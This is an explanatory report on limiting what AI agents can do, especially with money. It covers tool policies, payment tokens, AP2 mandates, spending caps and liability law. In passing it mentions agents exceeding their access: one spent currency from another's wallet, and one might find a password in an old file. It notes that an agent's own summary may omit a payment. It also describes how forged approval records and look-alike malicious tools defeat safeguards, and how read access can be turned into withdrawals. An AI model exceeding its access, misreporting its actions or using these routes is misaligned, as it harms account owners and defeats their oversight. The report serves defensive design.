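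### Policies written by a model

A language model that writes the policy can make mistakes or be tricked. To reduce the risk of it being tricked, Progent has the model write the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any outside content. Even without later updates, this policy cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. The remaining failures on ASB mostly involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues think a person would also find them hard to tell apart.

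An ambiguous request is a different problem. The PAuth paper anticipates the objection that nobody can derive precise permissions from imprecise language, and answers that its system addresses authorization. This is fair, but someone else must still decide what "please settle it" means. The office manager probably wanted the agent to pay the invoice, and a model that wrote a policy to allow this would have understood her correctly. But it would be wrong to assume from this that she had the right to ask for the payment.

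Forged records of approval can also defeat an authorization check. In the test of risk-aware causal gating, attackers' success rate rose from zero to 25% when they could forge the record that a user had confirmed an action. This was the same rate as without the authorization check.

The best protection is a short set of fixed rules that a person writes and no model can loosen. Progent supports such rules and blocks any call they forbid, even if the policy for the task allows it. The owner could write a rule that forbids the agent from making payments, without having to foresee any of its tasks. The proxy and the broker would have to enforce the rule too, because a program that the agent writes can contact the payment service without calling a listed tool.

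### Banning tool creation

An operator can avoid much of this risk by not letting the agent make tools. Eight of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) took a similar approach, limiting which tools their agents could reach or how the agents could use them. One described the tools as "very specific", and another had turned an adaptable agent into a predefined workflow.

If agents are banned from making tools, someone can test every tool before the agent uses it, the list of tools describes what the agent can do far more accurately, and rules about arguments, like Progent's, work as intended. But the operator also has to remove the command line and any tool that runs code, because an agent with either one can still write programs. The ban would then only stop it from saving them as named tools.

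How much least privilege reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the job. Software-repair agents benefit from making their own tools and would be nearly useless without a command line. In the test on financial workflows, however, skills that agents wrote for themselves made almost no difference.

A ban on making tools is therefore the better choice if the job repeats and people already know how to do it, or if nobody has the time and skill to maintain a sandbox. It also makes sense if the agent takes actions that can't be undone, such as payments, and the operator can't separate that work from the rest. It is a poor choice for research, programming and other work where each task is new. It also doesn't stop an agent from reaching an account without a new tool, such as through a shared bank login.

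The firm's owner could let the agent make tools in January and then stop it from making more. Once it has written the bank-statement program and someone has checked the results, she can keep the program as a fixed tool and turn off the agent's ability to run other code. When the bank adds a currency column in June, the program will fail. She can then let the agent revise it in a sandbox with one sample statement and no network access, check the new version, and once again turn off the agent's ability to run other code.

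## Limiting what an agent can do with money

Suppose the firm's owner wants the bookkeeping agent to pay suppliers without her approving each invoice. She could give it her bank password, a token that only lets it read the account, a token that lets it make certain payments, or a card with a small prepaid balance.

| Access | What the agent can do | Most it can spend |
|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Nearly everything she can do on the bank's website, including adding payees | Everything in the account, up to the bank's own transfer limits |
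| Read-only token | See balances and past payments | Nothing directly |
| Token limited by payee, amount and time | Pay one supplier up to 1,400 dollars before Friday | 1,400 dollars |
| Prepaid balance | Pay anyone who accepts the card | Whatever she has loaded |

The limited token comes closest to least privilege, because it covers one job and then expires. It should specify the supplier's account number as well as the supplier, since a common fraud is to send a real supplier's invoice with somebody else's bank details. The prepaid balance is cruder but easier to set up, because she doesn't have to know the payees in advance. Either way, the bank or card company has to enforce the limit, because the agent could rewrite a limit set in its own program.

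Banks already divide access like this for people. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) let customers appoint delegates, each with a separate username and password. Some delegates could only view an account, while others could also make specified transactions. An expert in American Banker's article says that corporate treasury systems already give software limited authority and log how it is used.

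### What read-only access exposes

A read-only token still lets an agent see whom the firm pays, how much and when. A criminal who got this information could write a convincing fake invoice for the usual amount in the usual week. Payments on a personal account may also reveal a medical condition or a divorce.

Read access to an account can sometimes lead to access to the money in it. Call-centre staff may verify a caller's identity by asking about recent transactions, and anyone who can read the account can answer. Some payment services check that a customer owns a bank account by sending it two tiny deposits and asking for the amounts. An agent that can read the account can supply the amounts, link the account to the payment service, and take money out through it. The agent also needs the account number, which data-sharing services often provide with the balance.

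Somebody also has to verify that a connection is read-only. Charles Schwab plans to let outside agents see balances and do research through the Model Context Protocol. IBTimes UK points out that the permissions Schwab sets, not the protocol, will stop these agents from trading, because the protocol can also carry payment instructions.

### Recording what the user agreed to

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a user has allowed an agent to buy. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported its launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. According to the vendor Eco, the protocol relies on a card, bank or cryptocurrency network to move the money, and version 0.2 came out in April 2026.

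The record takes the form of mandates, which are digital documents with signatures that reveal any later change. In the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate proves to a shop that the agent may buy certain goods. A payment mandate proves to the credential provider, the company that supplies the card or account details, that the agent may pay for them. If the user is present, she sees the final basket and approves both. If she is away, the purchase works like this:

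1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates that contain limits, such as a maximum price, and the agent's own public key. They should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The user approves the limits on a "trusted surface", a screen run by software that contains no language model.
3. The agent chooses the goods, and the shop sends it a signed description of the basket.
4. The agent fills in "closed" mandates for that basket and signs them with its private key. Each includes a hash of the shop's description, a short string that would no longer match if anyone changed the basket.
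5. The credential provider checks the payment against the user's limits and releases payment details for this purchase. The shop then checks the basket against the limits and completes the sale.

Conventional code does all the checking, because AP2 treats any agent as a potential attacker. Signed receipts record whether each party accepted or refused.

The shopping agent may not reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. Without this rule, a mandate for one 80-dollar purchase could pay for ten of them. The specification makes the agent responsible for following the rule, so a cautious credential provider would also keep its own list of used mandates.

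AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. The agent drafts the limits, and a user who approves "office supplies, up to 2,000 dollars" without much thought has authorized any purchase within those limits. The mandates also restrict only payments that go through AP2. If another payment service accepts the contractor's old key, the bookkeeping agent could pay through it without a mandate.

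Card networks use tokens, which are substitute card numbers, to limit agents' payments. The shop receives the token, and the network converts it to the real card number when the payment arrives. The network can therefore refuse a payment that breaks the token's limits, and it can cancel the token without replacing the card. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes Visa's conditions for companies that let agents pay. A company must register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. PYMNTS's *2025* (2025) reports that Visa's programme for agents had completed controlled purchases by the end of that year.

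A cryptocurrency wallet can also have limits if the money is held in a contract, a program that runs on the network itself. Ordinary wallets have no such program. The owner keeps one key and gives the agent another. The agent can use its key only to request payments, and the contract blocks any payment that would exceed a daily limit or go to an address that isn't on an approved list. The computers that run the network enforce these limits, so the agent can't get around them by writing a better script. The limits can still fail if the agent finds the owner's key or the contract's code has a mistake.

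### What a daily cap is worth

A cap limits how fast an agent can lose money. If the cap is $c$ dollars a day and somebody notices and stops the agent after $d$ days, the loss is at most

$$L = c \times d.$$

Suppose the owner caps the agent at 200 dollars a day, and a fault in one of its saved tools makes it pay the wrong account up to the cap every day. If she notices after three days, the firm has lost

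$$200 \times 3 = 600 \text{ dollars}.$$

OpenAI took 91 days to discover that its model had spent test currency from somebody else's wallet. With the same delay, the firm would lose

$$200 \times 91 = 18{,}200 \text{ dollars}.$$

With a cap of 200 dollars a day, an agent can lose 600 dollars if its owner notices the problem after three days, and 18,200 dollars if she notices after 91 days. To lose 18,200 dollars in three days, the agent would need a cap of more than 6,000 dollars a day. The owner would therefore do better to get a phone alert for every payment than to lower the cap from 200 dollars to 150. The alert should come from the bank, since the agent's own summary may leave out the payment, and it shouldn't go only to an inbox that the agent manages.

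A prepaid balance of $B$ dollars adds a second limit:

$$L = \min(B,\; c \times d).$$

If the card holds 1,000 dollars and has a daily cap of 200, the firm loses 600 dollars if the owner notices after three days and 1,000 if she notices after 91. Automatic refills remove that 1,000-dollar limit. A daily cap also applies only to the credential it is set on. An agent with three cards, each capped at 200 dollars, can spend 600 a day, so the owner needs a cap on the account that all three draw from.

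The formula gives the money that leaves the account, and some of it may come back. If the agent pays by credit card for goods that never arrive, the owner can dispute the charge. Goodwin explains that the card issuer must credit the customer after a reasonable investigation, and that the merchant bears the loss in practice. An owner who notices after three days could therefore recover some or all of the 600 dollars. If the agent pays from a cryptocurrency wallet, the owner can save only the money it hasn't yet spent, so a wallet needs a lower cap than a card. It also helps if the contract waits a day before paying a new address, so that the owner can cancel the payment.

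### Who bears the loss

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the rule that implements it, protect consumers against unauthorised transfers from their accounts. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a customer who reports the problem within two days loses at most 50 dollars, and one who reports it within 60 days loses at most 500. After that there is no limit. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

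Customers can lose this protection by handing over access to their accounts. The official text on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if it comes from a person who "was furnished the access device" by the consumer. This exception ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. An access device is any means of starting a transfer. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* (2016), an older edition of the regulator's commentary, gives debit cards and PINs as examples, and Wells Fargo's May agreement includes usernames and passwords.

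#### Is an agent a person?

Lexaris's copy of Regulation E defines a person as "a natural person or an organization". An AI agent is neither, so the exception may not cover it. The customer could still lose, because an unauthorised transfer must come from "a person other than the consumer". A bank could argue that an agent is only a tool, like bill-payment software, and that the customer who started it made the transfer herself. It could also argue that she gave her password to the company that runs the agent, and that the company is an organisation and therefore a person.

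Goodwin considers the matter largely settled, and says that anyone who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows unless the bank was told to stop or broke its own security procedures. Engadget likewise tells readers that banks wouldn't have to repay them. The Consumer Bankers Association is less sure. It warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, but lists as open questions whether giving an agent access triggers the exception, and what happens if the agent exceeds its instructions or an attacker takes it over. The association's doubt is significant because it represents banks, which would benefit if Goodwin were right.

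Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may unintentionally cover the losses from agents' mistakes. It points out that banks can be liable for "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that financial lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and perhaps lead to lawsuits.

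Goodwin's reading seems the more likely one if a customer typed her password into an agent and told it to pay bills. It is much weaker if the agent gained access on its own, by finding the password in an old file or opening the account itself, because then the customer never furnished anything. However, she might have trouble proving how the agent got in.

#### Businesses and credit cards

The firm's owner can't rely on any of this for her business account, because Regulation E protects only consumers. Goodwin explains that commercial payment orders fall under state law, in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If the bank and the customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally liable for the payment even if nobody authorised it. An agent that logs in with the owner's password and enters her one-time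 code may well satisfy that procedure.

Credit cards have a different test, under which a charge is authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Goodwin says this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. Card networks voluntarily go further than the law by promising cardholders no liability for unauthorised charges, but that promise still depends on what "unauthorised" means. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for low fees may send payments over cryptocurrency networks, where customers may have fewer rights.

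If the bank doesn't pay, the user may try to recover the money from the company that provides the agent. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight within all the user's limits but leaves an hour to clear customs, recheck bags and change planes. No statute settles whether the user authorised that ticket, so a court would look at what she said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. AP2's mandates would help prove what she signed, but not whether allowing an hour was reasonable. People at the bankers' symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims, partly because most online services require arbitration.

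#### What the banks' new terms change

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report on the terms, adds that the customer is responsible even when the agent exceeds its instructions. Customers must also withdraw the agent's access in time, keep proof that they did, and show it to the bank on request. A consultant asked what would happen if a customer could prove that she had told the agent to stop but it carried on.

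TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that under Citi's new terms, customers who give an outside agent access to their accounts are responsible for what it does, even if somebody hacks it. The terms don't place this liability on customers who use Citi's own AI tools. JPMorgan Chase's updated agreement, effective 1 January 2027, also treats everything an outside agent does as authorised by the customer, according to National Law Review.

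These terms may have less force on a personal account than they seem to. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that a bank's agreement can't make a consumer liable for more than Regulation E allows, or waive the consumer's rights under the act. The bank therefore hardly needs the new terms if the law already treats the agent's transfer as authorised, and can't use them to make it authorised if the law doesn't. Wells Fargo's demand for proof has a similar problem, because Regulation E only requires the customer to notify the bank. The terms still warn customers, and may have more force on business accounts.

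### Should banks let agents in?

Banks that keep agents out argue that they can't control what an outside agent does inside an account. An expert quoted by American Banker says a bank needs to confirm that it is dealing with the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission, and that the customer intended what the agent did. A shared password confirms none of these. Citi and JPMorgan Chase therefore allow outside agents only to read data through approved services. PNC's terms forbid transactions by outside agents unless the bank specifically permits them, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

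David Sacks argues that banks should instead support "user-directed agents". In a statement carried by The Blaze (2026), he pointed to American Express, which lets customers connect to Meta's assistant Muse and grant, limit and revoke its access. But he called read-only access a sensible interim step, and said full access with the customer's own credentials was a different category of risk that called for care.

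Both sides accept read-only connections, and neither recommends sharing passwords. They disagree about how soon an agent should be able to pay, and about who gets to decide. Sacks has the better argument on timing, at least for small payments. A customer who wants an agent to pay her bills may give it her password if her bank offers no way to give it limited access. A token with a set payee, a spending cap and an expiry date would be safer for her and for the bank. Banks would also have a better case for refusing shared passwords if they offered an alternative, as National Law Review notes.

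Banks have good reason to check agents before letting them connect, but a bank that alone decides which agents qualify could cite security as a reason to keep out those that move deposits elsewhere. A court has blocked the data-sharing rule written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and the bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House budget office for review in August 2026. National Law Review's list of open issues includes who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access.
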